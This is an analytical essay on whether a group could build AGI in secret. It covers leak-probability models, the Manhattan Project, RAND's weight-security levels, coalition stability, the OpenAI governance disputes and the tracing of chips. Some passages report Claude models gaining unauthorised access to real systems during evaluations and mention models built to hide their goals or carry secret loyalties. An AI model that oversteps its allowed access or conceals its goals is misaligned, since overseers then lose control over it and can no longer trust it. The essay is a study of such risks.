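| PRISM, the US National Security Agency's internet surveillance, which Edward Snowden revealed in 2013 | 30,000 | 6 | 0.0000041 |
| The Tuskegee study, in which the US Public Health Service withheld penicillin from African-American men with syphilis | 6,700 | 25 | 0.0000042 |
| Unreliable forensic tests at the FBI, which Frederic Whitehurst exposed in 1998 | 500 | 6 | 0.000245 |

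At the highest of these rates, the plain formula gives a secret known to 100 insiders about a 5 percent chance of exposure over two years, and one known to 5,000 insiders about a 71 percent chance over one year.

Grimes's own formula, 1 − e^(−t(1 − (1 − p)^N)), treats the chance that at least one insider leaks within a year as the average number of leaks per year. Since that chance can't exceed one, the formula never gives more than a 63 percent chance of exposure in the first year, even if millions of people know the secret. For 5,000 insiders over a year, it gives 51 percent, compared with 71 percent from the simpler formula. The two formulas barely differ for small groups, but the simpler one makes more sense for large ones. Using the simpler formula for the calibration too would lower the highest rate to about 0.000231 and the 71 percent to about 69 percent.

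Grimes also had to correct his model for groups that change in size. His original equation implied that the cumulative probability of exposure could fall as a secret's keepers died, which is impossible. In one example, it rose to 38 percent after 29 years and then fell. In *Correction*, Grimes (2016) replaced the equation with one that adds up the risk over time, so the total can only rise. His results for groups of constant size did not change.

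### How little three scandals can show

The estimates of p depend heavily on whom Grimes counted as an insider. For PRISM he used the agency's entire staff, and for Tuskegee the current number of officers in the whole Public Health Service, although far fewer people could have known. He deliberately chose large groups because they lower the estimated chance that any one member leaks, and he wanted his assumptions to favor the survival of conspiracies. A developer planning a secret project would want to err in the other direction and assume that each insider is more likely to leak.

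In the FBI case, the estimate of p depends heavily on how many people knew. Grimes counted 500 forensic staff, but only 28 agents worked on the hair analysis at the centre of the scandal. If only those 28 knew, the plain formula gives a p of about 0.0041, roughly 17 times his highest estimate. The table gives the chance of exposure at three rates.

| Insiders and duration | Lowest estimate (0.0000041) | Highest estimate (0.000245) | FBI case with 28 insiders (0.0041) |
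|---|---|---|---|
| 50 for one year | 0.02% | 1.2% | 19% |
| 100 for two years | 0.08% | 4.8% | 56% |
| 1,000 for one year | 0.4% | 22% | 98% |
| 5,000 for one year | 2% | 71% | Nearly 100% |

The sample is also biased in the other direction, because all three secrets came out, and looking only at exposed secrets makes people seem less discreet than they are. GCHQ hid its invention of public-key cryptography for more than 20 years, and other agencies may have kept secrets that are still unknown to outsiders. Grimes acknowledged this problem but thought that his generous counts more than made up for it. Nobody can check this without knowing how many secrets have stayed hidden. *Medical disinformation and the unviable nature of COVID-19 conspiracy theories* (Grimes, 2021) applied the model again with the lowest estimate from 2016, so it adds no new evidence about p.

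Insiders also differ in how likely they are to leak, and their chances of leaking aren't independent, because a decision that disgusts one engineer will probably disgust several. But a complaint can stay inside an organisation for years. Whitehurst wrote several hundred letters to his superiors between 1992 and 1997 before he exposed the FBI's tests, and people had questioned the ethics of the Tuskegee study since the mid-1960s, but it continued until 1972. A developer can use the model to compare a project of 50 people with one of 5,000, but not to work out whether the risk for either is 1 percent or 20.

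### Leaks about unreleased models

AI companies have recently leaked far faster than Grimes's estimates suggest. In August 2025, GitHub, Microsoft's code-hosting service, accidentally published details of OpenAI's GPT-5 shortly before its launch. In March 2026, an accidental leak revealed that Anthropic was testing a model more capable than any it had released, which the company then confirmed (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic acknowledges testing new AI model representing ‘step change’ in capabilities*). Anthropic announced the model, Mythos, in April. The leak exposed close to 3,000 files, and within days the company also accidentally leaked the source code of Claude Code, its programming tool (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic mistakenly leaks its own AI coding tool’s source code*).

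Suppose 500 people had known about Mythos for three months when it leaked. Grimes's method would then give a p of about 0.0055, more than 20 times his highest estimate. At that rate, a project with 100 insiders would have a 17 percent chance of exposure within four months. Both the 500 and the three months are guesses, but p would still be above his highest estimate if ten times as many people had known.

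Staff have also talked to journalists on purpose, as worried Anthropic and OpenAI employees did with Mills. People who worry about a model their company has announced would presumably worry more about an AGI it was hiding.

However, a company that plans to announce a model within weeks has little reason to guard the news closely, and it has to prepare publicity and brief partners, which a secret project would not do. Some models also stay out of the news until their developers choose to discuss them. In August 2026, for example, Anthropic itself disclosed that it had a model more capable than Claude Mythos 5, according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic details unreleased Model 2, new alignment concerns* (2026). Because the press can't report on secrets that are kept, its coverage is likely to exaggerate how often these companies leak.

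### The Manhattan Project

The Manhattan Project is the usual example of a huge project that stayed secret. It employed about 129,000 people at its peak in June 1944, including some 84,500 construction workers, according to the US Army's official history, Vincent Jones's *Manhattan: The Army and the Atomic Bomb* (1985). The project cost about $2 billion, mostly for the factories that produced uranium and plutonium. The public learned of it only when President Truman announced the bombing of Hiroshima in August 1945.

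Most of the workers were not insiders. General Leslie Groves, who ran the project, insisted that people know only what their jobs required. *Life* magazine estimated in August 1945 that a few dozen people had understood the whole project and that perhaps a thousand more had known it involved atoms. These figures are probably too low, but even with 1,000 insiders, the chance of exposure over three years would have been 52 percent at Grimes's highest leak rate. If all 129,000 workers had been insiders, exposure would have been practically certain.

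The army also investigated staff, censored mail from Los Alamos, the laboratory in New Mexico that designed the bomb, and asked newspapers not to write about atomic energy. The US Department of Energy's *The Manhattan Project: An Interactive History* counts more than 1,500 investigations into leaks of classified information. In March 1944 the *Cleveland Press* published an article about a mysterious town in New Mexico that named the laboratory's director, J. Robert Oppenheimer, as the man in charge. The secret survived these leaks, although Grimes assumes that one leak exposes everything. But wartime censorship and patriotism helped Groves keep the secret, and a private company would have much less help of this kind.

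The Manhattan Project failed to keep its secrets from Soviet intelligence. Klaus Fuchs, a German-born physicist in the British team at Los Alamos, and Theodore Hall, an American physicist still in his teens, separately gave the Soviet Union information about the plutonium bomb. David Greenglass, a machinist there, passed on sketches of parts. The bomb the Soviet Union tested in 1949 was largely a copy of the American design. Historians did not publicly identify a fourth spy at Los Alamos, Oscar Seborer, until 2019.

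If about 2,000 people worked in the laboratory for an average of two years, four spies amount to one for every 1,000 person-years, about four times Grimes's highest rate. None of the four told the public. An AGI project could similarly stay hidden from the public while spies stole its weights, and it might not discover the theft for decades.

Secrecy also slowed the work and made it more dangerous. The physicist Richard Feynman recalled in *Surely You're Joking, Mr. Feynman!* (1985) that young soldiers at Los Alamos had solved three computing problems in nine months without knowing what the numbers were for. After he got permission to tell them, they solved nine in three months. They also found better ways to organise the calculations, so knowing the purpose may not account for the whole improvement. At the Oak Ridge uranium plant in Tennessee, Feynman found that staff did not know a nuclear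 reaction could start if they stored too much of their material together.

Oppenheimer wanted scientists at Los Alamos to discuss the bomb freely with one another, and Groves reluctantly accepted this. Open discussion let the scientists combine their knowledge quickly, but it also let Klaus Fuchs, a physicist there who was spying for the Soviet Union, do the same.

### Fewer people, more machines

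One argument from 2025 is that AI labour could make such a project much easier to keep secret. If AI systems did most of the research, a small group of people could direct work that now takes hundreds or thousands. AI systems don't resign or go home to their families, and their owner has far more control over them than over employees. Under the plain formula, replacing 950 of 1,000 insiders with AI would cut the chance of exposure over a year from 22 percent to 1.2 percent at Grimes's highest rate, or from 98 percent to 19 percent at the rate implied if the FBI case had only 28 insiders.

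The saving might come too late. People have to build the AI researchers before they can be replaced by them, and those people will know roughly what the company has achieved even if they later move to other work, so the formula should include them. A project also needs electricity, chips, buildings and contracts, and the people who provide these may notice something unusual even if they don't know what it is.

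If a project has fewer insiders, each one may not be as discreet as before. In a group of 50, everyone may know nearly everything, so one defector can do more damage, and a quarrel among a few leaders matters more. Grimes pointed out that insiders quickly exposed even relatively small conspiracies such as Watergate. Proponents of the argument reply that the public might dismiss a lone employee's warning as hype, since companies have made so many extravagant claims about AI. Someone with convincing evidence would be harder to dismiss, and a government or a rival would probably need less persuading than the public.

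AI systems can also do things their owners don't expect. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes three incidents, which the company reported in July 2026, in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to real computer systems during safety evaluations. The models were running without their usual cybersecurity safeguards and reached the internet because of a configuration error. They were not trying to expose a secret, but an organisation could learn from such an intrusion into its systems that an unusually capable AI existed. AI labour therefore replaces some of the risk from disloyal or careless people with a risk that Grimes's model does not cover.

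### RAND's five security levels

A thief is more likely to be a professional than a disgruntled engineer. *Securing AI Model Weights*, a report by the research organisation RAND (2024), defines five security levels by the kind of attacker that a system could probably stop. It drew on interviews with about 30 experts, including government specialists and security staff at leading AI companies.

| Level | Attackers that the system can probably stop |
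|---|---|
| **SL1** | Amateurs, and hackers who try the same simple attack on everyone |
| **SL2** | Professional hackers making a moderate or untargeted effort |
| **SL3** | Criminal syndicates, industrial spies and disloyal employees |
| **SL4** | Ordinary operations by leading state intelligence services |
| **SL5** | The few operations that the most capable states consider most important |

Each level includes the protections of those below it. SL2 mostly means applying good ordinary practice everywhere. At SL3, an organisation has to assume that an attacker may already be inside, so it restricts who can reach the weights, and even those people can use them only through software that makes copying difficult. SL4 adds special hardware, because a state may know of software flaws that nobody else has found. SL5 requires a network with no connection to the outside world and eight independent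 layers of protection, compared with four at SL4 and two at SL3. In 2024, RAND considered SL5 impossible with existing technology.

The weights of a frontier model can fill several terabytes, so a company can make them harder to steal by limiting how fast data leaves the computers that hold them. If the weights take up five terabytes and the connection carries one megabyte per second, a complete copy takes nearly two months to transfer. A thief would have to remain unnoticed that long or find another way to get the weights out.

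Experts agreed much less about the upper security levels than the lower ones. Some told RAND that SL3 would be enough against anyone, while others thought no system could seriously hinder a top-priority operation by a major state. Some also insisted that a few dozen people at most should have access to the weights, while others considered such a limit unnecessary or unworkable.

### Where the companies stand in 2026

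Available estimates put the leading companies at about SL3. In July 2025, *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) stated that no company had reached SL3. Lisa Thiergart, who leads work on a standard for SL5, guessed in an undated talk, *Security*, that most leading laboratories were finishing SL2 and moving into SL3, with a few perhaps starting on SL4. *Closing the AI Security Gap*, which covers events up to at least April 2026, puts the leading companies at roughly SL3. These are all outsiders' judgements, and nobody can check them because companies don't publish enough detail.

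A company at SL3 can probably stop criminals and a single disloyal employee, but not a major intelligence service. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap* lists security among the areas where the company must improve "quickly and dramatically". *Closing the AI Security Gap* also describes a breach in April 2026, in which an unauthorised group used a contractor's access to reach Mythos Preview on the day Anthropic announced the model's limited release. The group could use the model without copying its weights, and a developer loses exclusive control for as long as such access lasts.

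The *International AI Safety Report 2026* found no confirmed, publicly documented theft of model weights as of December 2025. RAND had earlier counted one or two irreversible leaks of leading models, but Meta, for example, had already shared the weights of its first Llama model with outside researchers before they appeared online. The lack of a known theft is only mildly reassuring. Seborer's name took more than 70 years to come out, and most highly skilled intruders go unnoticed for years, according to RAND. A state that stole a model would also have good reason to keep quiet about it.

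Peter Jordan, in *Securing AI Labs could actually make things worse*, asked why investors had put $40 billion into OpenAI if governments could steal an AGI as soon as the company built it. One possible answer is that a commercial company can survive a theft. A foreign intelligence service is unlikely to take its customers, and a criminal who copied the weights would still need enormous numbers of chips to serve those customers. A project that depends on having the only AGI would lose much more from the same theft.

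### Whether secrecy makes theft easier

A secret project that sells nothing could protect its weights more easily because it could cut its computers off from the internet. RAND noted that commercial models have to be available online, which makes them hard to isolate, and that companies would need new technology to serve customers at SL5. But a secret project would still have to bring in data and send out results, and it would need some outside connection to trade on financial markets or work with other laboratories. A system used only for research would be easier to isolate than one that had to make money.

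If nobody knew about the project, no foreign intelligence service would make stealing its AGI a top priority. Secrecy would help a new, unknown team most, because well-known companies are already targets, and a spy who broke into one looking for an ordinary model might find the AGI.

A secret project would have trouble getting help with security. RAND expected that achieving all of SL5 would probably require help from the national security community. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026), a preliminary draft, leaves open whether private companies can investigate their own staff well enough or need the government to do it. For *AI Security Priorities*, Gekker, Steratore and colleagues (2026) asked leaders in industry, government and civil society what would most improve AI security. Sharing information about threats and incidents ranked second in importance,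 behind a national policy to deter theft and sabotage by foreign states. A project hiding from its own government could hardly ask that government for protection, and reporting a break-in to other companies would reveal that the project exists.

*AI Security Priorities* discloses that several of its authors work for firms that sell security services and could profit from its recommendations. But the recommendations' dependence on outside help is consistent with RAND's earlier conclusion. It also suggests that a state project could reach SL5 more easily than a private one, even if both were equally secret.

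### Methods are harder to guard than weights

A rival that cannot get the weights may still steal the research methods behind them. Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues (2026) applied RAND's five levels to these methods in *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, using a workshop and interviews with 20 experts. They identified 44 ways to steal or leak the methods. The experts thought it highly feasible for attackers at every level to exploit people, including through casual conversations.

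Limiting data transfer does little to keep methods secret, because an important idea may fit into a few sentences. Workshop participants thought that even an idea as valuable as the attention mechanism, the basis of modern language models, could have leaked through an overheard phone call or a chat at a party. Methods are also spread across code, documents and people's memories, so a company can't lock them all in one place.

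Stolen methods are less immediately useful than stolen weights, because the thief still needs chips, data and engineers to train a model. But they can improve every model the thief builds afterwards. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues cite an estimate that better methods halved the computing power needed to reach a given performance about every eight months between 2012 and 2023. At that rate, four months of progress has the same effect as about 40 percent more computing power. A well-funded rival might buy that much hardware, so stealing ordinary improvements may not save it much time. A breakthrough that made AGI possible would be far more valuable, and the largest rivals would be best able to use it.

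### The price in money, time and staff

A company on the commercial path also has to pay for security, so the secret project's added cost is only what it spends beyond that. Moving from SL3 to SL5 would account for most of this extra cost. Thiergart and colleagues propose buildings modelled on the US government's rooms for its most sensitive intelligence, AI chips with protections that current products don't fully provide, and two people present whenever anyone enters the most sensitive areas. Some of this takes years to prepare. Their task force, a non-profit group that includes security engineers from leading AI companies, wants SL5 to be possible by 2028 or 2029.

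Even then, the task force aims to let companies switch to SL5 within six months of deciding to. A typical lead of four months would end before the switch was complete. A developer would therefore have to pay for the protection well before it knew whether it would reach AGI first.

The attackers that SL5 is meant to stop have budgets of up to $1 billion for a single operation and the equivalent of 1,000 experts working for years. A defender may not have to match these resources, because one good barrier can defeat many expensive attacks. A company with tens of billions in revenue could afford to spend $1 billion on security, but the expense would be harder to bear for a secret project without sales. Gekker and colleagues argue that some useful security measures make no commercial sense for any single company, so they recommend public investment.

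Diverted staff are the easiest cost to see. Anthropic moved about 150 product engineers to security work, according to reports on its August 31, 2026, announcement. eSecurity Planet's *Anthropic Tightens Claude Security After Agents Access Live Systems* describes the move as temporary and part of an earlier company-wide effort that also covered reliability and privacy, whereas ITPro's *Anthropic resumes model testing after recent cyber incidents* presents it as current. These engineers make up nearly 3 percent of Anthropic's roughly 5,300 employees. If each costs the company $1 million a year, an invented but plausible figure, the total is $150 million a year. Anthropic also loses the products they would otherwise have built.

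Restrictions on computing could cost much more than the engineers. Thiergart and colleagues would keep each group of computers that holds the weights inside one building. Data too large for the building's narrow outgoing connection would have to leave on encrypted storage devices, so training one model across several sites might become impossible or require very different methods. If it became impossible, a company with its chips split equally among four sites could use only a quarter of them for its largest training run. If security left a tenth of the computing covered by Anthropic's $69.8 billion in commitments for the next 12 months idle, the waste would be about $7 billion a year, more than 40 times the assumed cost of the engineers.

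Researchers would also get less done. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues expect the top two levels to limit researchers' travel and communication and to divide information among separate groups. These restrictions harm work on methods more than the protection of weights, because researchers find new methods partly by talking to one another. A secret project would also lose outside collaborators and have trouble recruiting people it couldn't tell about the job.

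The time lost to security can matter more than the money spent on it. Suppose a team is four months ahead of its nearest rival and has 12 months of work left before AGI. If extra security slows its research by 10 percent, it finishes 1.3 months late and loses a third of its lead. If the slowdown is 25 percent, the work takes 16 months, and a rival that took fewer precautions would reach AGI at the same time without having stolen anything.

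Spending too little on security is risky too. Suppose a project with 100 insiders has a 5 percent chance of a leak over two years and a 30 percent chance of a theft. If the two risks are independent, the project has a 67 percent chance of avoiding both. That is slightly below the 69 percent break-even probability for a developer with logarithmic utility and a $22 billion prize, and the team would still have to build AGI and profit from it.

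## What it takes to hold the group together

A group that keeps out spies still has to trust its own members. Suppose five people agree to build AGI in secret and split the proceeds equally. If the one who runs the computers later keeps everything, the other four have no legal remedy. Courts generally refuse to enforce agreements to deceive investors or the government, and a lawsuit would reveal the project.

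The four could threaten to expose the project, but anyone who carried out the threat would lose any hope of a share and might go to prison. A member who already has a fair share could make the same threat to get a bigger one. Paying that member once doesn't end the danger, because they still know the secret.

The members at least need one another's skills until the system works. After that, whoever directs it can have it do the others' jobs, so the agreement is weakest once there are gains to divide.

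### A coalition that enforces itself

*Coalition Formation in Political Games* (Acemoglu, Egorov and Sonin, 2006; journal version 2008) models groups that have no outside authority to hold them to their promises. Its motivating examples are juntas and dictatorships, where losing a power struggle can mean exile or death.

In the model, each member has a fixed amount of power, and any part of the group with more than half the total can throw out everyone else. Members who are thrown out get nothing and can't return, and those who remain divide the prize in proportion to their power. The same rules then apply to the smaller group, so before joining a purge, each member has to consider whether they would be thrown out next. A coalition is self-enforcing if no smaller part of it is both self-enforcing and strong enough to throw out the rest.

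If two members have power 3 and 4, the stronger has more than half of the total of 7 and takes everything, so the pair is not self-enforcing. The same is true of any pair with unequal power.

In a group whose three members have power 3, 4 and 5, a purge needs more than 6 of the total 12. No member has that much alone, but any two do. The members with 3 and 4 could throw out the one with 5, but the member with 4 would then throw out the one with 3. The weaker partner in any such plot foresees this and refuses to join, so all three stay, with shares of 25, 33 and 42 percent.

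If a fourth member with power 10 joins, the total rises to 22 and a purge needs more than 11. The newcomer is by far the strongest but can't win alone, and no one can safely ally with it. Even the members with 4 and 5 have only 9 between them, so if they helped the newcomer purge the third member, it could then throw them both out. The original three have a combined power of 12, just enough to throw out the newcomer, and they know their own coalition is stable. They therefore throw the newcomer out, which raises the weakest member's share from 14 to 25 percent.

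The newcomer loses because they are too powerful to trust. If they could irreversibly reduce their power to 4.5, they would be safe, and the member with 5 would lose their place instead. Several trios would then be both stable and strong enough to win, and the one with the least total power would form because its members would get larger shares.

| Members' power | Power needed for a purge | Who remains | Who loses their place |
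|---|---|---|---|
| 3, 4, 5 | More than 6 | 3, 4, 5 | Nobody |
| 3, 4, 5, 10 | More than 11 | 3, 4, 5 | 10 |
| 3, 4, 4.5, 5 | More than 8.25 | 3, 4, 4.5 | 5 |
| 2, 3, 4, 5 | More than 7 | 2, 3, 4 | 5 |
| 3, 4, 8 | More than 7.5 | 8 | 3 and 4 |

Recruiting a weak colleague can also be dangerous. If someone with power 2 joins the original trio, the trio's two weaker members can replace the strongest with the recruit.

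### How large a stable group can be

With a simple majority rule, coalitions of three or more can be self-enforcing, but pairs generally can't. Acemoglu and colleagues therefore expect juntas of three to be more common than juntas of two. Two founders could keep a secret project hidden more easily than a larger group, since each extra insider makes a leak more likely, but they would have less reason to trust each other.

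Not every larger group is stable either. If the members' powers are almost but not exactly equal, the stable sizes are 1, 3, 7, 15 and so on, where each size is double the previous one plus one. A group of four or five fails because three of its members can form a majority and trust one another. A group of six fails because its strongest three members slightly outweigh the other three. A group of seven is stable because a majority needs at least four members, and a group of four, five or six would fall apart, so nobody wants to start a purge.

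One resignation can therefore make a stable group unstable. If one of the seven leaves, the three strongest of the remaining six can throw out the other three. But the exact group sizes don't deserve much weight, because they depend on everyone knowing precisely how powerful everyone else is, and colleagues in a real project would often misjudge that.

Requiring more than a simple majority for a purge doesn't necessarily protect the weak. Suppose the trio with power 3, 4 and 5 adopts a 60 percent rule. The two stronger members together have 75 percent of the power, enough to throw out the weakest. Afterwards, the member with 5 has only 56 percent of what remains and can't throw out the member with 4. The rule makes the two stronger members safe from each other, so they no longer need the third. Only a threshold of at least 75 percent would protect the member with 3.

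### Where an AGI team differs

The model fits an AGI team badly because power within the team could change very quickly. In the original trio, the member with 5 needs only a little over 7 to outweigh the other two combined. Administrator rights over a system that can do the work of a million people could easily make up the difference. The other two have reason to act before that happens, so they might purge the member even if that member had no intention of betraying them.

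People who lose their place are also harmless in the model, but in a secret project they can expose everyone. Suppose a leader and four others have equal shares, and exposure would leave the leader with nothing. Taking one colleague's share would raise the leader's from 20 to 40 percent, and a leader who cares only about the average payoff would do this if the chance of exposure were below 50 percent. Taking all four shares would raise the leader's to 100 percent, and the same leader would do this if the chance of exposure were below 80 percent. The chance would be about 80 percent if each of the four independently had a one-in-three chance of exposing the project.

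The threat of exposure thus protects even junior members whose power would hardly count in the model. But a leader could pay them to keep quiet, or could destroy the evidence they would need. The threat stops working altogether once the leader is strong enough to survive exposure.

A leader's fear of colleagues can also slow the work. *The Political Economics of Non-democracy* (Egorov and Sonin, 2026) reports that dictators threatened by palace coups often choose loyal people over competent ones for jobs that require competence. The leader of an AGI project who did this could lose much of a lead that might last only a few months.

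### The dispute at OpenAI in 2017

OpenAI's founders faced a version of this problem long before anyone was close to AGI. They started OpenAI as a nonprofit in 2015, but by 2017 they believed AGI would require far more money than they could raise in donations. Elon Musk, one of the largest donors, negotiated with Sam Altman, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever over a new for-profit company.

OpenAI (2024) published many of the emails during its later legal fight with Musk. In one from September 2017, Musk proposed to appoint four directors, with three more seats for the other founders. He wrote that he would "unequivocally have initial control of the company", but that this would change quickly as the board grew to 12 or 16 people. At 16, he would have a quarter of the votes.

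However, each new director would have needed the approval of all but one of the existing directors, so Musk's four appointees could have blocked the board expansion that was supposed to reduce his control. He may never have meant to do this, but the others would have had to trust him not to block it.

On September 20, Sutskever and Brockman wrote to Musk that the plan gave him a path to "unilateral absolute control over the AGI". He had told them that their greatest power was their ability to leave, but they argued that once the company was really on track to AGI, it would be much more important than any individual. They also admitted that they had neglected control because they thought their equity was good enough. Musk replied nine minutes later that discussions were over and he would stop funding OpenAI until they made a firm commitment to stay.

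Both sides wanted commitments that the other wouldn't give. According to OpenAI's *The truth Elon left out* (2026), Musk then asked for two more board seats, a promise from Brockman and Sutskever not to quit for some time, and an agreement not to recruit staff away. They never accepted, partly because Musk would have remained free to start a competitor. Bloomberg Government's *Altman Testifies About ‘Hair-Raising’ OpenAI Chat With Musk* (2026) reports Altman's later testimony that Musk said he wanted control only in the early days but wouldn't sign a contract saying so. In Arab News' *Musk ‘wanted 90 percent’ of OpenAI, Altman tells feisty tech titan trial*, Altman recalls that Musk first proposed taking 90 percent of the equity and always wanted a majority.

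Altman was a defendant when he said this, and OpenAI chose which emails to publish, so neither source is neutral. Brockman's private notes are less flattering to OpenAI. In November 2017 he wrote of Musk that "the true answer is that we want him out", but also that it would be wrong to convert the nonprofit without him. Musk left the board in February 2018.

As in the example with powers 3, 4, 5 and 10, the richest participant ended up outside and three less powerful ones stayed. But Musk left after concluding that OpenAI was bound to fail; the others did not vote him out. A loser in the model disappears, whereas Musk started the rival company xAI in 2023 and sued OpenAI in 2024.

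### What the lawsuit established

Musk mainly claimed that the founders had broken a charitable trust by turning OpenAI into a commercial business. In January 2026, Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers let the case against OpenAI go to trial. Her *Order Denying OpenAI Defendants' Motion for Summary Judgment*, published on FindLaw, sets out the dispute using largely uncontested facts, including the emails and Brockman's notes.

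In May, an advisory jury found that Musk had sued too late, and the judge adopted its verdict and dismissed his claims. The jurors found that any harm to him occurred before the cut-off dates, which ranged from August 2021 to August 2022 depending on the claim, according to International Business Times' *Musk-Altman Feud Latest* (2026). Musk said he would appeal. Daily Sabah's *OpenAI wins courtroom battle as jury rejects Musk lawsuit* notes that the case ended before the jurors could weigh its merits. The litigation therefore revealed much about what the founders wrote to one another, but did not settle whether anyone broke a binding promise.

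A member of a secret project who lost their share would be in a much worse position than Musk, who could afford the best lawyers and was suing an organisation that operated in public. Even he had no ruling on who was in the right more than eight years after the dispute.

### When the parent organisation wants the system

Even a team whose members trust one another may have to hand its AGI to its employer, the outcome that snarles listed first in 2011. The employer usually owns what its staff create, and it controls the computers and the accounts used to access them. A team that fled with a copy of the weights would have to find thousands of chips elsewhere while the legal owner searched for the team.

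The people who run an organisation can also move its assets. After OpenAI created its for-profit subsidiary in 2019, it transferred to it "substantially all" of the nonprofit's intellectual property and all of its employees, according to FindLaw. OpenAI announced the subsidiary publicly, and the nonprofit still governed it. In a secret project, a similar transfer could leave junior members with claims on an organisation that owns almost nothing.

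But ownership isn't always enough to hold a group together. On November 17, 2023, OpenAI's nonprofit board dismissed Altman as chief executive, saying he had not been consistently candid with it. The board had the legal right to do so. Microsoft, OpenAI's largest investor, then offered to hire Altman and Brockman, and more than 700 of about 770 employees signed a letter threatening to follow them unless the board resigned. Sutskever, who had voted for the dismissal as a director, also signed. Within five days of the dismissal, OpenAI had agreed to bring Altman back under a new board.

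The staff won because OpenAI would have been worth little without them and because they could go to Microsoft, which had plenty of computers and extensive rights to OpenAI's technology. They may also have acted partly for money, since a planned share sale would have let many of them sell their equity. Because they organised openly, each could see that hundreds of others had signed.

Insiders in a secret project would have few of these advantages. They couldn't circulate a public letter, and a rival could hardly offer them all jobs without learning what they had built. Once the AGI could do their work, threatening to resign would achieve little, as Sutskever and Brockman foresaw in 2017. Before then, however, a parent organisation that seized the project might lack the people who knew how to finish the system, even if it had the computers.

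### Shares and divided keys

On the commercial path, shares solve much of the problem because courts protect them and owners can sell them. In a secret project, a share is only a promise by whoever controls the system. OpenAI's 2017 negotiators noticed that shares could give their holders little power even in an ordinary company. In a text conversation between Brockman and Shivon Zilis, Musk's liaison, one of them asked what power a percentage of shares would have if the board held all of it.

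Frequent payments are safer for members than a promise of later payment. A member who receives their share of the profits every week can lose at most one week of past earnings if someone cheats them. But the payments would leave a trail for investigators, and a leader can't hand out political power in weekly instalments.

Another remedy is to encrypt the weights and divide the key among the members. The cryptographer Adi Shamir published a way of doing this in 1979. In its simplest form, the key is the height at which a straight line crosses the vertical axis, and each person gets one other point on the line. Infinitely many lines pass through a single point, so one person alone learns nothing about the key. Any two people can draw the line and read off the height. To require three people, the group uses a parabola, which takes three points to determine.

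The group has to decide how many members must agree to use the system. If three of five are enough, any three can use it without the other two. If all five have to agree, each has a veto, and the system becomes unusable if one of them dies or disappears. Suppose each member independently has a 5 percent chance of being unavailable at a critical moment. A key that requires all five then fails 23 percent of the time, while one that requires only three fails about 0.1 percent of the time.

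Dividing the key protects the weights only while they are in storage. To run the system, the members have to decrypt the weights, and whoever administers the computers may then be able to copy them. Special hardware could prevent anyone from accessing the decrypted weights and require the members' approval for each task. But an AGI might carry out millions of tasks a day, too many for the members to read, so they would have to approve most of them without knowing whether one was designed to help a colleague take over.

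### Mutual monitoring

The members could keep a record of everything the system does, allow sensitive work only in pairs, and inspect one another's finances. Davidson and colleagues recommend that AI developers examine models, training data and code for secret loyalties, and adopt security measures strong enough to bind senior executives. They wrote this advice for companies that can bring in outside auditors. In a secret project, each new auditor would be another insider, and without auditors the people checking the system would often be the ones who built it.

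The members also have to be able to act on what monitoring reveals. If they discover that the leader has copied the weights, they need some way to stop the copy from running. Otherwise they can only threaten exposure. A divided key could let them shut down the original, but not a copy on computers they don't control. If the leader's AGI could secure its position within hours, the members would have to discover the copy at least that fast, and a monthly audit would be of little use.

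### Building the agreement into the AGI

The members could instead train the AGI to give each of them the agreed share and to refuse any order to change it. If this worked, nobody would have to rely on the others' continued goodwill, because even the most powerful member could not use the system to throw someone out.

The first difficulty is agreeing on how to combine the members' values, which one reader of snarles's post considered the hard part. The reader warned that people might end up by mistake with a combination that would suit nobody.

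Majority voting, for example, can fail to give any answer. Suppose Ana, Ben and Carla each rank three uses for the AGI.

| | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Ana** | Profit | Political influence | Medical research |
| **Ben** | Political influence | Medical research | Profit |
| **Carla** | Medical research | Profit | Political influence |

Two of the three prefer profit to political influence, two prefer political influence to medical research, and two prefer medical research to profit. Whichever use the AGI chose, a majority would prefer another.

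They could avoid the vote by giving each person a third of the computing power. This works reasonably well if Ana wants money and Carla wants medicine, but badly if two of them want to run the same country or one wants to use their third to attack the others. The AGI would then need rules about what counts as an attack, and the three would have to agree on those too.

The members would also need to verify that the system had the goals they agreed on. Whoever ran the training could have made it secretly loyal to themselves, and researchers have already built demonstration models that hide their goals until they can act on them. A hidden loyalty could be very difficult to detect, according to Davidson and colleagues, and it could pass from one generation of AI to the next as each system helped build its successor. The members would therefore have to check every new version and make sure that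 nobody had kept an earlier copy to retrain privately.

This remedy could be very strong if the group could reliably inspect an AGI's goals. Otherwise, the group would depend entirely on the honesty of whoever trained it. The group would also need to word the agreement correctly the first time, because an AGI that refuses to let one member change it might refuse to let all of them correct a mistake.

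### What the risk of exclusion does to each share

Suppose a successful project is worth $1 trillion, and five members agree to take $200 billion each. As in earlier examples, each member has logarithmic utility and would have $1 billion on the commercial path and $1 million after failure. A member cheated out of their share also ends up with $1 million. For each chance of exclusion, the table shows a member's average share of the proceeds if the project succeeds, and the minimum chance of success that makes joining worthwhile.

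| Chance of exclusion after success | Average share | Chance of success needed |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 20% | 57% |
| 10% | 18% | 63% |
| 25% | 15% | 75% |
| 40% | 12% | 94% |
| 50% | 10% | Not worth joining even if success is certain |

The probabilities of exclusion are invented, but the effect doesn't depend on the exact figures. A member who thinks there is an even chance of losing their share should stay on the commercial path, no matter how good the project's technology and security are.

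If the other four each face a 25 percent chance of exclusion and the person who directs the system takes whatever they lose, that leader's average share is 40 percent. The project can therefore be attractive to the leader but a bad bargain for everyone the leader needs to recruit. Promising the recruits larger shares wouldn't solve this, because each would need a promise of almost 27 percent to average 20 percent, and four such promises add up to more than the whole prize.

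## How governments could find, stop or take over the project

Even if the members of a secret project stay loyal to one another, officials can trace the chips, electricity, money and people it needs. Unlike a rival company, a government can order the project to stop or take the system for itself.

### Chips, electricity and people

Chips are the easiest of these to trace because very few companies can make them. Taiwan's TSMC makes almost all advanced logic chips, and only three firms make the high-speed memory AI chips need (Koopmanschap and Barten, *How to Catch a GPU*, 2026). Epoch AI has traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them. It attributes another 1.1 million to China, and the remaining 3.4 million belong to smaller companies or unknown owners. Koopmanschap and Barten think further tracing would leave about a million chips unaccounted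 for, so the largest hidden cluster could contain roughly that many at most.

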